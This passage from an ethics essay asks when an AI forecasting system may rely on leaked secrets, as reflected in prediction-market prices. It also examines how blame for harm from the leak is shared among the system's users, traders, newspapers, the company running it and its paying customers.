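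Forecasts based on secrets often fail these conditions. There is usually a clean alternative, a forecast from public sources alone, though it would be less accurate. It is hard to be open about the source when the system's only evidence is a price rise. The biggest difference is timing. Researchers studied the RockYou passwords after the theft, when the company and its users could already respond to it. A forecast is useful only before the event, when exposing a secret plan can do the most damage.

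These conditions also show when a forecast based on a leak would be easiest to defend. Suppose an employee leaks a document showing that a company is hiding a dangerous fault in its aircraft, and an AI forecaster uses it to estimate the chance of a crash. The public has a strong interest in knowing the risk, there may be no honest source for the information, and the company has no good claim to keep the fault secret. The employee may still have broken a promise, but using the forecast could save lives.

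### Does the user share the blame?

Suppose the manager of a shipping company asks an AI forecaster for the chance of a strike on Iran. Because of the officer's purchases, it answers 40% instead of 10%, and the manager keeps a tanker out of the Gulf. The manager didn't cause the leak or know about it, and the decision earns the officer nothing. The crew is safer, and it is hard to say whom the manager has wronged.

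One objection is that the company still benefited from a wrong. People who innocently buy stolen goods may have to return them. But the manager can't give a probability back, and sending the tanker into danger would help nobody. Ignoring a credible warning could even wrong the crew.

Whether it is wrong to use the forecast depends more on what the user does with it than on the forecast itself. A trader who bets on the 40% may take money from people who don't know what the officer knows. A newspaper that prints the forecast on its front page helps to warn Iran. If the trader and the newspaper don't know about the leak, they don't deserve much blame, but both can add to the leak's harm in a way that the manager probably doesn't.

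Learning about the leak changes what the user should do. If the manager learns before the strike that the forecast reflects a soldier's secret, it still seems right to keep the tanker away, but not to tell other people about the forecast. A user who deliberately avoids finding out has a weaker excuse. Someone who chooses a forecaster because it advertises that it follows suspected insiders should expect some of its forecasts to rely on leaks.

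Ordinary users can't be expected to investigate every price. Even Polymarket doesn't know who most of its account holders are, as Sethi notes in *Guessing Games*. The company that runs the forecaster is much better placed to check, because it chooses the sources and can see when a price has jumped without any news. It therefore has more responsibility than its users, even if it can't identify the trader either.

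Paying for the forecast doesn't automatically make the customer an accomplice. If the system uses only public prices, none of the subscription reaches the officer. If the company buys tips, the customer's money helps pay for the next leak, and a customer who knows this shares some of the blame.

Customers can also encourage leaks indirectly. If they choose forecasters only by accuracy, companies have a reason to look for secrets and no reason to disclose them. One person with a cheap subscription has almost no influence over this. A hedge fund that provides a large part of a company's income can insist on a contract that bans paid tips and requires records of sources, so the fund has less excuse for not asking for these terms.
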